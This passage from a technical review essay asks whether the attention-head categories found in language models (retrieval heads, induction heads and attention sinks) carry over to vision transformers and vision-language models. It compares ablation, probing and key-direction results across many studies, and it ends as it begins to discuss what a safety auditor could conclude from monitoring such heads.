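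The dispute also affects comparisons between text and images. The original text score uses the answer tokens, while Li and colleagues use the question tokens. In Kadir and Sonntag's experiment, changing only the tokens replaced about half of the top heads, roughly the same share that differed between text and images in Li and colleagues' study. Comparing text heads selected from the answer with image heads selected from the question could therefore show an overlap of about half even if modality made no difference.

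### What the shared name can claim

The original definition of a retrieval head excludes image retrieval heads because they have no word to copy. A looser definition, under which a head attends to whatever evidence the question requires, covers both text and images. But researchers also use this definition to select the heads, so finding heads that fit it is weak evidence on its own. Better evidence is that pointer heads found on one set of images pick the right image on another, and that about half of the top text heads in a VLM are also top image heads. If similar attention is the criterion, the shared name is justified for a substantial group of heads, but not for all of them.

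Disabling text heads harms text retrieval and disabling image heads harms image retrieval, so the two groups have comparable roles, but this does not show that they have the same role. To show that, researchers would need to divide the heads into shared, text-only and image-only groups, disable equal numbers from each, and compare the effects on both tasks with those of disabling random heads from the same layers. If disabling the shared heads did the most harm to both tasks, this would support a common retrieval mechanism. If disabling each specialised group harmed only its own task, "retrieval head" would be better understood as a name for a family of heads.

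None of the four studies compares QK or OV circuits, which would test for shared structure. The writer test comes closest, but it measures what information a head's output contains on particular inputs, and a classifier can recover the same information from heads with quite different weights.

A head that retrieves both text and images uses the same matrices for both, since it is a single head (usually inherited from the language backbone). But it may not follow the same rule in both cases. The line-break head that Luger and colleagues studied has one set of weights and three apparently unrelated behaviours. A retrieval head could likewise use some directions of its QK matrix to match words with words and others to match words with image patches.

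Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by asking a model the same question about two haystacks, one containing a sentence about a red kettle and the other a photograph of one. They could then insert the head's query from the text run into the image run. If the head still attends to the photograph, the same query works for both kinds of evidence. To test the output, they could train a classifier to recognise the kettle's colour from the head's output on photographs, then apply it to the head's output on sentences.

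## Do induction heads exist outside text?

An induction head has to find a match and copy what followed it. With images, the pattern [A][B] … [A] → [B] can describe two quite different tasks.

In label copying, a model matches images but copies a word. Suppose a prompt shows a photograph of an unusual bird labelled "dax", a photograph of a tool labelled "blick", and then another photograph of the same kind of bird. To label the last photograph, the model has to match it to the first and copy "dax". In content copying, both the match and the copy are visual. For example, if a picture of patterned wallpaper is missing a patch, a model could fill the gap by finding another place where the surrounding pattern occurs and copying the patch from there.

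A VLM that outputs only text can copy labels using heads inherited from its language backbone, so it provides little evidence about what a ViT would develop by itself.

### The circuit without words

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out how a small transformer copies labels. Their model has two layers, with one attention head in each and no MLPs. It reads a series of items, each followed by its label, and then one of the items again. In the first layer, a previous-token head lets each label attend to the item before it. In the second, an induction head uses this to find the right label, by having the repeated item attend to the label that followed it earlier.

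This circuit works just as well when the items aren't words. Muşat and colleagues replaced the items and labels with random vectors in a simplified version of the model. They proved that training can change only 19 independent quantities in the weights, under idealised assumptions such as weights that start at zero. In their experiments, three of these were enough, one for the attention of each of the two heads and one for copying the label into the output.

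For content copying, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, used a context of random vectors e₁ to e_T. The final vector e resembles exactly one of them, at a random position t₀, and the model has to predict a vector v that depends on the one after it:

$$e = C\,e_{t_0} + \xi, \qquad v = W\,e_{t_0+1} + \varepsilon$$

C and W are fixed matrices, and ξ and ε are noise. The task has no vocabulary, and the model can't memorise which vector follows which, because both vectors are new in every example. Whenever a transformer learned the task, previous-token heads and induction heads appeared when the error dropped, with the previous-token heads in an earlier layer.

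Gonon and colleagues then froze the attention blocks and retrained only the input and output layers on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The model learned the new task quickly, so a match-and-copy circuit can form without text and then work on images, at least small ones in a prepared sequence.

Induction is harder with photographs cut into patches, because many of the patches are nearly identical. Suppose a head's attention score is 8 times the similarity between two patches, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. If one earlier patch matches exactly and 100 others are unrelated, the exact match gets 97% of the attention. If the other 100 are patches of the same sky, with a similarity of 0.9, the exact match gets only 2%. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can weight earlier contexts by how well they match, instead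 of counting only exact repeats. A visual induction head would need this kind of soft matching, and would also have to match something more distinctive than how a single patch looks.

### Adding a second modality

Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, studied label copying with two kinds of input. Their main experiments use artificial vectors instead of text and images. Each modality has its own classes, and each class is a random prototype vector to which the researchers add noise. A prompt contains eight examples and a query:

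$$x_1,\,x'_1,\,\ell_1,\;\dots,\;x_8,\,x'_8,\,\ell_8,\;x_q,\,x'_q$$

Here x comes from the first modality, x′ from the second, and ℓ is their shared label. The model has to give the label of the final pair. A transformer could also do this by memorising which classes have which labels, so Huang and colleagues tested the model on classes it had never seen and on familiar classes with their labels swapped. In both cases, the model needs the examples in the prompt to answer correctly.

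In one experiment, a two-layer transformer was trained in stages that imitate how developers build a vision-language model. It first learned from one modality alone, with 8,192 classes. A second modality was then added through a small connecting network, and the model trained on both. With 256 classes in the second modality, it performed well on new classes, apparently because it already had a circuit for copying labels.

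To follow this circuit, they measured how much attention each position in the first layer pays to the position before it. In the second layer, they measured the attention from the query to the correct labels:

$$\text{IndStrength} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{P}} A_{q,j}$$

The set 𝒫 contains the positions straight after examples of the query's class. Across training runs with different data, these measures correlated with accuracy as follows:

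| Measure | One modality | Both modalities |
|---|---|---|
| attention one position back, layer 1 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| attention to the correct labels, layer 2 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| share of answers that are any label in the prompt | 0.65 | 0.02 |

In the first stage, the model learned to attend to the previous position and to answer with a label from the prompt. In the second stage, both behaviors stayed roughly constant while attention to the correct labels grew. Huang and colleagues conclude that training on the new modality refines an existing induction head instead of creating another one.

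They also argue that the model kept attending exactly one position back even though each example now had two vectors before its label. The evidence for this is less clear, because they call the correlation between accuracy and attention two positions back negligible in the main text but report it as 0.48 in the appendix.

Disabling the strongest previous-token head reduced accuracy from 97.0% to 19.9%, and disabling the strongest induction head reduced it from 97.0% to 6.2%. Random guessing would also give about 6.2%, because the second modality used 16 labels.

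In a further test, the researchers replaced one modality's vectors with zeros. Accuracy fell to 33.6% when they did this to the second modality, but to 6.3% when they did it to the first. The larger drop is harder to explain. If each label reads the vector just before it, removing the first modality should do little harm, because that vector and the last one in the query both come from the second. Huang and colleagues suggest that the circuit remains anchored in the first modality's representation. Zeros never occur in training, so they may also disrupt the model in some other way. Substituting vectors from a wrong class would help to tell these explanations apart.

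Rotary position encoding made the circuit harder to learn. With the same data, models that used it were less accurate than models with added position vectors, and their previous-token and induction patterns were more diffuse, though the query still attended most to the correct label. Models with any of the four position encodings tested could reach nearly perfect accuracy when the data was diverse enough and the prompts were short. Many VLM backbones, including those of the Qwen family, use rotary encoding, so a low induction score in one of them doesn't rule out the circuit.

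Huang and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with real images in the second modality. On photographs from 16 categories, the model reached about 58% accuracy, which they call non-trivial. But those prompts contained only two classes, so guessing between the two labels would score about 50%. The results on Omniglot are more convincing, and they improved with the quality of the image encoder.

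### When both modalities train together

The order of training mattered a great deal. When Huang and colleagues trained a new model on both modalities from the start, its accuracy depended mostly on the number of classes in the second modality. In prompts with two classes, raising the number of training classes in the first modality from 2,048 to 16,384, with the second held at 2,048, lowered accuracy from 59% to 56%. Making the same increase in the second modality, with the first held at 2,048, raised accuracy from 59% to 89%. Some other combinations did not fit this pattern, but the first modality clearly no longer dominated.

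They attribute the reversal to position. Each label comes directly after a vector from the second modality, so the easiest previous-token head to learn is one that reads that vector. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited to accuracy scores and includes no measurements of the heads. Training a model with x′ before x would test the explanation. If it is right, the first modality should then dominate.

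If it holds, the induction heads of a VLM built on a language model match images using a circuit learned from text. A model like Chameleon, trained on text and images from scratch, might instead build its circuit around whichever modality usually comes just before the text it predicts. The name "induction head" would apply to both, but the heads could respond differently when a caption conflicts with an image.

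### From artificial vectors to Qwen2.5-VL-3B

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a VLM with 576 heads in its backbone. They gave the model labelled example images and a new image to label, and measured attention from the final token to the correct label. For the text-only model Qwen2.5-3B, they replaced each image with a description.

Four of the VLM's top five previous-token heads were in the text model's top ten, and seven of the VLM's top ten were in the text model's top 20. By chance, an average of 0.35 of those ten would be in the top 20. The paper's main text also reports the figure of seven for induction heads, but the appendix gives it only for previous-token heads, so the inheritance of induction heads, which matters more here, is less well documented. Overlap between previous-token heads is also less surprising, because these heads can attend by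 position alone.

The researchers next disabled heads while the model answered 50 new queries:

| Heads disabled in Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 74% |
| top 5 previous-token heads | 65% |
| top 5 induction heads | 58% |
| both groups | 56% |
| random guessing | 50% |

The order is the same as in the small model, but the evidence is much weaker. A fall of nine percentage points is only four or five queries, and the fall of 16 points is eight. Huang and colleagues also did not disable random heads for comparison. In the retrieval experiments, disabling random heads from the same layers sometimes reduced a model's accuracy by more than half.

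Finally, they fine-tuned the VLM on 100 examples of the task and tracked the same heads. Attention to the correct label rose together with accuracy, while the previous-token heads' scores stayed flat. Throughout training, the model always answered with one of the labels in the prompt, so training improved its choice between them. These results closely resemble the second stage of the artificial experiment. However, any mechanism that reads the correct label from the prompt might increase attention to that label, even if the mechanism doesn't rely on a previous-token head.

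The two models also differ in how they represent an image. In the artificial task, a whole "image" is one vector, so a head can read it by looking one position back from the label. In Qwen2.5-VL, an image takes up many tokens, so the same head could read at most the last of them. The circuit could still work if earlier layers had already collected the image's identity near the label, but Huang and colleagues didn't trace that step. The score used on the VLM doesn't test for it either, because a retrieval head that attends to the right label would also score highly.

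### Vision transformers trained alone

For an ordinary ViT, there is only an informal proposal. In it, early heads that attend to the patches around a given patch act as the previous-token head, and a later "composition head" gathers their information into the central patch. The model might, for example, combine a green patch and several patches with edges into a grasshopper's head. The author offered this "composition circuit" as a hypothesis and had not yet looked for the second head. Nobody seems to have published a test since.

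The observations behind the proposal are sound, but they don't single out induction heads. Attention in the ViT studied is mostly local in early layers and more global later, as other studies of ViTs have found, and many kinds of processing would produce that change. The proposal also doesn't explain why a second head is needed to bring information from neighbouring patches to the central patch. When a head at the central patch attends to its neighbours, its OV circuit already writes their information there.

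More importantly, the proposed circuit has no step that matches the current patch to an earlier copy of that patch. It would assemble neighbouring features into an object, which resembles what a convolutional layer does. Even if researchers confirmed the circuit, it would share induction's step of reading at fixed offsets, but not its search for a match or its copying. High composition scores between two ViT heads would not be enough to identify the circuit as induction.

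Induction may be of little use to a ViT classifier, which never has to predict a patch. It would more clearly help a model trained to restore hidden patches, and protein models with a similar training task are the closest known case.

### Induction in protein models

*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin et al., 2026) examines ESM-3 and ESM-C, transformers that predict hidden amino acids in a protein. Like a ViT, they have no causal mask. Proteins often contain two copies of a segment, sometimes with mutations, so a model can predict an amino acid hidden in one copy from the other. ESM-3 did this correctly for 99.8% of random sequences with exact repeats, 99.0% of natural proteins with exact repeats, and 79.0% of natural proteins with mutated repeats.

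To find the components responsible, the researchers estimated how much each one affected the prediction when they altered the other copy of the segment. About 17% of ESM-3's heads and MLPs were enough to preserve over 85% of its performance on mutated repeats. Of the 149 heads that this procedure selected consistently, 99 attend to positions at fixed offsets before or after the current one, 43 favour particular amino acids, and seven are induction heads.

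These ESM-3 heads attend from the hidden amino acid to its counterpart in the other copy and raise the probability of the amino acid there. Induction heads in language models attend one position later, because a language model predicts the next token, while ESM-3 predicts the token at the hidden position. Both kinds of head attend to another copy of the token the model has to predict. But the usual induction score measures attention to the position after the match, so it would be close to zero for ESM-3's heads.

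The matching also needs more preparation. In a text model, the query can come from the current token. A hidden position has no amino acid to compare, so the model has to identify the position from the context on both sides. The fixed-offset heads seem to supply this information. Pomerants and colleagues found that these heads contribute little to the output directly but influence the induction heads, as do MLP neurons that respond to chemically similar amino acids. These neurons could help explain how the model tolerates mutations.

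An equivalent experiment on images would use a ViT trained to restore hidden patches. One could fill a grid with random textures, copy a block of 4 by 4 patches to another part of the grid, and hide one patch in the copy. An induction head should attend from the hidden patch to the corresponding patch in the original block, keep attending to that patch when the original block is moved, and help to restore the hidden content. Random textures would prevent the model from guessing the hidden patch from its neighbours. Slightly altering one block would then test soft matching.

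### Learning from examples in DNA, pixels and music

Other evidence comes from models that predict one element after another, as language models do. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and Revsine, 2025) found that the DNA model Evo2 gets better at applying a rule as the prompt contains more examples of it.

Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, extended this to eight kinds of data. They used 100 rules that change one string of eight bits into another, for instance by reversing it, and represented the bits as nucleotides, coloured pixels and so on. To check that a model learned from the pairing of inputs and outputs, they also shuffled the outputs among the examples. These are some of the results with the longest prompts:

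| Model | Data | Accuracy, correct pairs | Accuracy, shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | text | 30.0% | 16.1% |
| Evo2-40B | DNA | 33.2% | 15.2% |
| ProGen2 | proteins | 26.4% | 16.5% |
| ImageGPT-large | images | 43.5% | 18.3% |
| Musicroll-50M | piano music | 17.3% | 16.3% |

Models of integer sequences and time series also benefited from correct pairs, but a chess model did not. The chess model's failure could be due to how the researchers encoded the task.

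ImageGPT is the most interesting case because it predicts an image pixel by pixel in raster order and had no text training. It shows that a model trained only on pictures can learn rules from examples in a prompt. However, the rules it learned best differed from those the other models learned best. Between any two of the other five successful models, the amount that correct pairs helped on each rule correlated at 0.35 to 0.89. ImageGPT's correlation was 0.44 with the language model but only 0.06 to 0.15 with the remaining four. It was unusually good at reversing strings and shifting bits, perhaps because pictures contain many symmetrical and slightly displaced shapes.

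None of these results identifies an induction head. Breslow and colleagues never tested a model on an input that had already appeared among the examples, so a head that finds an exact match and copies the output paired with it could not have produced the answer. The models must have done something more general, though this may have included copying individual bits.

Successful copying would not show that a non-text model has induction heads either, because the model could copy by another mechanism. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a dedicated copying component to language models with 1.7 billion parameters. The modified models repeat random sequences better than ordinary ones, but with sequences of 128 tokens they have 4 induction heads instead of 13 to 15.

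ImageGPT would be easy to test for induction heads because it has a causal mask and a fixed vocabulary of 512 colours. Researchers could feed it the same random sequence of colours twice in a row and apply the original induction score unchanged. No such test seems to have been published. The speech recognisers mentioned earlier contain language models, so their induction heads aren't evidence that such heads form from training on sound.

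### Which text head should an image head match?

Even within text, several kinds of head now compete for the role that researchers first gave to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find these, they took a head's average output a̅ on correct prompts for a task and inserted it into a prompt p̃ with shuffled answers. The score is the resulting change in the model's output f for the correct answer y:

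$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

A head with a high score can lead the model to give, say, the opposite of a word, even when the examples no longer show that rule.

Yin and Steinhardt ranked the heads of twelve language models by induction score and by function-vector score. In seven models, the top 2% of the two rankings had no heads in common, and in the other five, 5 to 15% of these heads overlapped. The smallest model has only 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head. But the scores are related. In most models, function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95% of all heads, and some had been induction heads earlier in training.

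This relation can make ablation studies misleading. Removing the top induction heads reduced accuracy on few-shot tasks, in which the model learns from a few examples in the prompt. But when Yin and Steinhardt spared any that were also top function-vector heads, removing the rest had about the same effect as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did substantial damage. Olsson and colleagues had measured how much prediction improves later in a text, and on that measure induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters.

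The choice of task probably explains much of this. Yin and Steinhardt describe their few-shot prompts as ten examples and a new input whose answer is not in the prompt, so a head that can only copy is little help. When the pattern itself is in the prompt, induction heads can be essential. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing induction heads reduced two smaller models to chance on artificial token sequences and severely impaired a model with 3 billion parameters, while removing random heads had little effect.

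*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token-level induction heads, which copy the next token, from concept-level ones, which copy the meaning of a whole word. If "windowpane" consists of the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", a token-level head about to copy the word attends to "window", while a concept-level head attends to "ane", where the model has assembled its meaning.

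With its token-level heads disabled, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words. Disabling the concept-level heads instead made it worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms, but it copied nonsense normally. When asked to copy a sentence with 32 token-level heads disabled, it paraphrased the sentence. The separation between the two groups' effects was similar in two other models but less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

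An image head can correspond to any of these, depending on what the task requires:

| Task with images | Is the answer in the prompt? | Closest known head |
|---|---|---|
| give a bird the invented name of an earlier bird of its kind | yes, in the same tokens | token-level induction head |
| name an object in English after an earlier example named it in French | only its meaning | concept-level induction head |
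| name the colour of a new object after examples that pair objects with colours | not necessarily | function-vector head |
| restore a hidden patch in a repeated pattern | yes, as image content | induction head in a protein model |

The heads that Huang and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-VL-3B fit the first row best, because the model always answered with a label from the prompt. These heads produce the same output as a token-level head, although they match the kind of object in the photograph rather than an identical token. But the researchers did not measure function-vector scores, so some of the five heads they disabled may also help to represent the task. One could test this by disabling the induction heads with low function-vector scores, then doing the reverse, and running the bird task and the colour task each time. If the first group matters only when the answer can be copied, "induction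 head" describes it well. If disabling it also prevents the model from naming a new object's colour when that colour isn't in the prompt, these heads do more than the term "induction head" describes.

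## Are attention sinks in text and images the same thing?

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention despite seeming irrelevant. The name describes only this pattern, whereas retrieval heads and induction heads are named for what they do. Sinks occur in language models, ViTs and VLMs, but on different tokens in each.

In a language model, the sink is usually the first token. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, examined ten VLMs and found that the backbone determines which text token becomes the sink. The sink is the first token with Qwen3 and Mistral backbones, and a newline in the opening instructions with Qwen2.5. In the seven models whose layers can all attend to the whole prompt, this token received 49% to 77% of the attention from the question.

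In a ViT, the sinks in deeper layers are often patches of plain background, such as sky. A VLM has the text sink of its backbone and may also have visual sinks, which are a few image tokens that draw attention regardless of the question.

### Somewhere to put unused attention

A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it can't attend to nothing. According to the do-nothing account, a head with nothing to add can attend to a sink instead, and if the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head writes almost nothing. The induction heads described by Elhage and colleagues behave this way when the current token hasn't appeared before.

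Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, worked out what this requires. Suppose a head puts at least 1 − ε of its attention on token s, its output has a length of at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V_max. Then

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

If V_max is 1, the sink gets 90% of the attention and the output has length at most 0.05, then the sink's value has length at most about 0.17. Fesser and colleagues also trained a single head to output zero for some tokens and reproduce the others. For the tokens that required a zero output, the head learned to direct attention to one token with a value near zero.

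The measurements by Zhang and colleagues fit this account only partly. In the four full-attention models with strong visual sinks, the text sink's value vector was at most about a tenth as long as a typical image token's. Yet at the layers they examined, the text sink supplied 38% to 66% of the length of the heads' output. This is possible because the sink gets most of the attention and the heads write little else. So a head that "does nothing" may still add a small, fairly constant vector. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a stronger version in models that process video, audio and text, where the sink's value acts as a shared bias added to every token's output.

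### Patches that hold information about the whole image

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reported that about 2% of the patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after the first third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They mostly occurred at patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

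To find out what the outliers contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens:

| What the classifier predicts | Accuracy from an ordinary patch | Accuracy from an outlier patch |
|---|---|---|
| the patch's position | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet category | 65.8% | 69.0% |

The outlier tokens had lost much of the information about their own patch but held more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues proposed that the model detects redundant patches and reuses their tokens to store and process global information.

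They then trained new models with a few extra learned tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The outlier patches disappeared. In DINOv2, adding registers raised the score of a method for finding objects without labels from 35.3 to 55.4 on one benchmark. In OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, even though the outliers also disappeared.

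Neither experiment shows that the model uses the stored information. As with the writer heads, a classifier can find information that later layers don't use. Registers might also absorb the outliers just as well if the outliers served only as a harmless place to put attention.

### Registers without retraining

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that the outliers in a 12-layer OpenCLIP model appear after the MLP of layer 6, and that the strong attention to them comes afterward. Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP seem to drive the outliers. When they copied such neurons' highest activations to a different token and set the neurons to zero on all other tokens, the outlier moved to that token.

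Adding a blank token to the trained OpenCLIP model and moving the outliers there left its ImageNet accuracy at 71.3%. Setting the neurons to zero without giving the outliers a new location lowered accuracy by about 20%. The model evidently needs the outliers, but they don't have to be inside the image.

The results partly support the storage account. In DINOv2, a classifier could identify an image's ImageNet category with 84.5% accuracy from either the added token or an outlier patch, compared with 73.3% from a central patch, so global information collects wherever the outlier is. But Jiang, Dravid and colleagues report that an attention bias can replace the outlier token. If that bias is the same for every image, as the term suggests, the model can't depend on the outlier for information about a particular picture.

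In other models, the longest vectors hold the least global information. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested individual registers in image generators. Classifiers reached an accuracy of about 0.9 on some registers but only about 0.02 on those with the longest vectors. Registers can store global information when a model is designed to use them that way. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), for example, uses them to exchange information between several images. However, *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) warns that a model's summary of an image may then no longer correspond well to its individual patches.

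### Two kinds of sink in one vision transformer

Fesser and colleagues found evidence for two kinds of sink in the same model. A do-nothing sink should have a very short value vector, while a *broadcast sink* should have one of ordinary length, so that every position attending to it receives nearly the same substantial update. In the largest DINOv2 model, do-nothing sinks were concentrated in the early and middle layers and broadcast sinks in the deeper ones.

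They then changed the sinks in pretrained ViTs and measured how much the final patch vectors changed:

| Intervention | Effect for do-nothing sinks | Effect for broadcast sinks |
|---|---|---|
| set the sink's value to zero | small | large |
| use a sink's value from another image | small | fairly small |
| use an ordinary token's value | large | large |
| remove attention to the sink | large | large |

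The second row is evidence against the storage account. If broadcast sinks mainly passed on the content of the image, replacing a sink's value with one from a different image should do a lot of damage. In the heads tested, it did much less damage than replacing it with an ordinary token's value. So the outlier patches may hold global information, but these heads take largely the same thing from them for every image. Other heads might still use the part that varies.

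Registers take over both roles. In a DINOv2 model trained with registers, most register sinks had the short value vectors of do-nothing sinks, and a smaller group looked like broadcast sinks. So we can't tell which role the registers took over just because the outlier patches disappeared.

Another way to test the do-nothing account is to make sinks unnecessary. Fesser and colleagues trained a ViT with gates that can scale down what the heads write. Compared with a model without gates, do-nothing sinks fell from 0.25 to 0.00 per image, as the account predicts, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. The drop in do-nothing sinks is a fragile result, because under a stricter definition the model without gates had at most 0.02 per image. Each design was also trained only once.

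### Visual sinks in vision-language models

*See What You Are Told* (2025) reported that visual sinks in VLMs contribute much less to the residual stream than other image tokens do. It argued that these sinks arise through a mechanism inherited from the language model, the same one that produces text sinks.

Zhang and colleagues tested this idea by comparing keys. They defined a visual sink as an image token outside the object in question that receives at least 100 times its even share of the attention on the image. Qwen3-VL-8B had about four per image, which together took 66% of that attention. In all seven models with substantial visual sinks, the similarity between an image token's key and the text sink's key separated sinks from other image tokens almost perfectly. (They subtracted the average image key first, because all image keys share a common component.)

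They then edited keys in the four of these models that have full attention in every layer. In the three models with Qwen3 backbones, removing the keys' component along the text sink's key eliminated the visual sinks' share of attention, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The fourth, Pixtral-12B, needed a slightly different edit because its image keys generally point away from the text sink. When they gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the attention on the image.

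When Zhang and colleagues removed the visual sinks throughout these four models, the text sink's share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points, but accuracy changed by at most three points. The visual sinks had drawn 29% to 77% of the image attention at the layers where they were strongest, but supplied 3% to 16% of the length of the heads' output. Their value vectors were short and pointed in nearly the same direction as the text sink's. In two models, the researchers instead moved the visual sinks' attention to the rest of the image, which did not improve accuracy.

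In these models, visual sinks are nearly extra copies of the text sink. They matter mainly to people who use attention maps to see which parts of an image a model attends to. Before the edit, the most-attended image token was never in the object the question asked about. Afterwards, it was in that object in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model. Attention maps also depend on the layer. *SAGE* (2026) found that attention in early and late layers of a VLM collapsed onto nearly the same regions whatever the prompt, while attention in the middle layers changed with the prompt.

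Google's Gemma-4 models are an exception. Most of their layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, so when an image takes up many tokens, the question tokens may be unable to attend to the text sink before it. In these layers, a few image tokens receive 63% to 81% of the attention to the image. Their value vectors are of ordinary length and make up most of the heads' output. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted in the window, the image's share of the question tokens' attention fell from 51–60% to 14–19%, and much of the rest went to the text before the image. Shrinking the image also removes detail, so the test isn't perfect, but it suggests that the image sinks partly replace text outside the window.

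The direction of the text sink's key may also matter for tokens that are not sinks. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) found that ordinary image and question tokens have smaller positive or negative components along this direction, and that changing these components shifts attention between the image and the question. So the direction could still be important even though removing a few visual sinks does no harm.

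### Massive activations and the origin of sinks

Sinks in both text and images often have *massive activations*, meaning that a few dimensions of their residual stream vector have far larger values than the rest. Fesser and colleagues show how this can attract attention. In a simplified head of dimension d, the attention score for the sink is

$$S = \frac{\lambda\,\sigma\,\gamma}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here λ is how strongly the reading position carries the feature that should trigger attention to the sink, σ is the strength of the QK circuit in that direction, and γ is the length of the sink's vector along that direction. A massive activation raises γ, but raising σ instead could have the same effect without a massive activation.

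The usual rescaling before each layer limits γ, but a massive activation still helps because it makes the rescaled vector nearly constant. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, one equal to 1,000 and the rest about 1. The large entry accounts for 99.6% of the squared length, so the rescaled vector hardly changes whatever the other entries are. The head can therefore give the token a similar key and value on every input.

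But sinks can form without massive activations. The vectors of Gemma-4's visual sinks are at most about twice as long as those of a typical image token. Similarly, for text, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the components that produce sinks in GPT-2 and notes that each is dispensable in other models that still have sinks.

A VLM's language backbone does not seem to inherit its visual sinks from the vision encoder, although the encoder produces sinks too. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) distinguishes the encoder's sinks from the backbone's and identifies both by their massive activations. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that the backbone largely ignores tokens that were sinks in the encoder. The backbone's own visual sinks are different tokens, which use the same dimensions as the text sink.

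Visual sinks received 2% of the image attention in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, which has the same vision encoder but a different backbone. This suggests that the backbone explains the difference, although the models' further training also differed. Backbone size also matters, since the share was 8% in InternVL3.5-2B, which has a smaller Qwen3 backbone.

### A sink token or a sink head?

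Researchers use "sink" both for a token that attracts attention and for a head that sends its attention there. The two are hard to separate because the attention score depends on both the token's key and the head's query. Each head also has its own value matrix, so the same token can have a value near zero in one head and an ordinary value in another.

The 3.9 sinks per image in Qwen3-VL-8B and the 0.25 do-nothing sinks per image in a ViT are different quantities. Zhang and colleagues averaged attention over heads and counted image tokens, while Fesser and colleagues counted the heads with a sink in each image.

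Some heads do specialise. In one DINOv2 model, certain heads had a sink on nearly 80% of inputs, while others in the same layers never did. In the VLMs with visual sinks, heads that put most of their image attention on sinks gave the relevant object less attention than an even spread would. Heads that put less than half of their image attention on sinks gave the object 10 to 30 times as much as an even spread would. This specialisation let Kadir and Sonntag use sink heads as a control for general damage.

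Attending to a sink may be only one of a head's behaviours. An induction head tested only on text without repetitions would look like a sink head, although it is just inactive on that text. The label "sink head" is therefore useful only if the researcher specifies which inputs the head attends to the sink on and whether it does anything else on other inputs.

### Where the shared name holds

By the first criterion, similar attention patterns, the term "attention sink" fits all three kinds of model, but the studies set very different thresholds. One threshold is 100 times an even share, which in a V\* image with about 3,300 tokens is only 3% of the attention on the image. To count sinks in their own ViTs, Fesser and colleagues required at least 90% of positions to put at least half of their attention on the same token. The sink tokens also differ. In text they tend to have a fixed position,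 while in a ViT they are often plain patches, wherever those occur in the image.

The second criterion, similar effects when disabled, separates do-nothing sinks from broadcast sinks. The results seem to conflict, since removing attention to a do-nothing sink caused large changes in ViTs, while removing visual sinks hardly affected four VLMs. This is probably because the VLMs still had a text sink to absorb the attention. In a ViT without such a substitute, the attention moves to tokens with real content, and the head produces output when it should stay inactive. Disabling the VLMs' text and visual sinks together would give a fairer comparison.

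Within those four VLMs, visual sinks and text sinks match most clearly on the third criterion, shared QK and OV structure. The same heads process both, and the two kinds have similar key directions and similar value directions. Gemma-4's visual sinks share the key direction but not the small values, so they match only on the QK side. The do-nothing sinks in a ViT function similarly to text sinks, but none of these studies directly compares the QK and OV circuits around sinks in a ViT with those in a separate language model, so whether the circuits match is still unknown. Broadcast sinks resemble text sinks in where the attention goes but contribute much more to what the heads write, so the shared name is misleading unless it refers only to the attention pattern.

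## What can a researcher or safety auditor conclude from a borrowed head name?

Suppose an insurer uses a VLM to assess claims for damaged cars. Each claim includes a written statement, a scanned invoice and a photograph of the damage, and an auditor wants to know whether the model's decisions depend on the photographs. The auditor has read that language models need retrieval heads to use evidence in a text, and that VLMs have retrieval heads too. The auditor therefore plans to watch those heads and report that the model ignored a photograph whenever none of them attends to it.

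The plan assumes that the finding about language models is sound, that the heads in the VLM are of the same type, that they do the same job on photographs, and that no other heads do that job. Any one of these can be wrong even if the other three are right.

### Where the inference can fail

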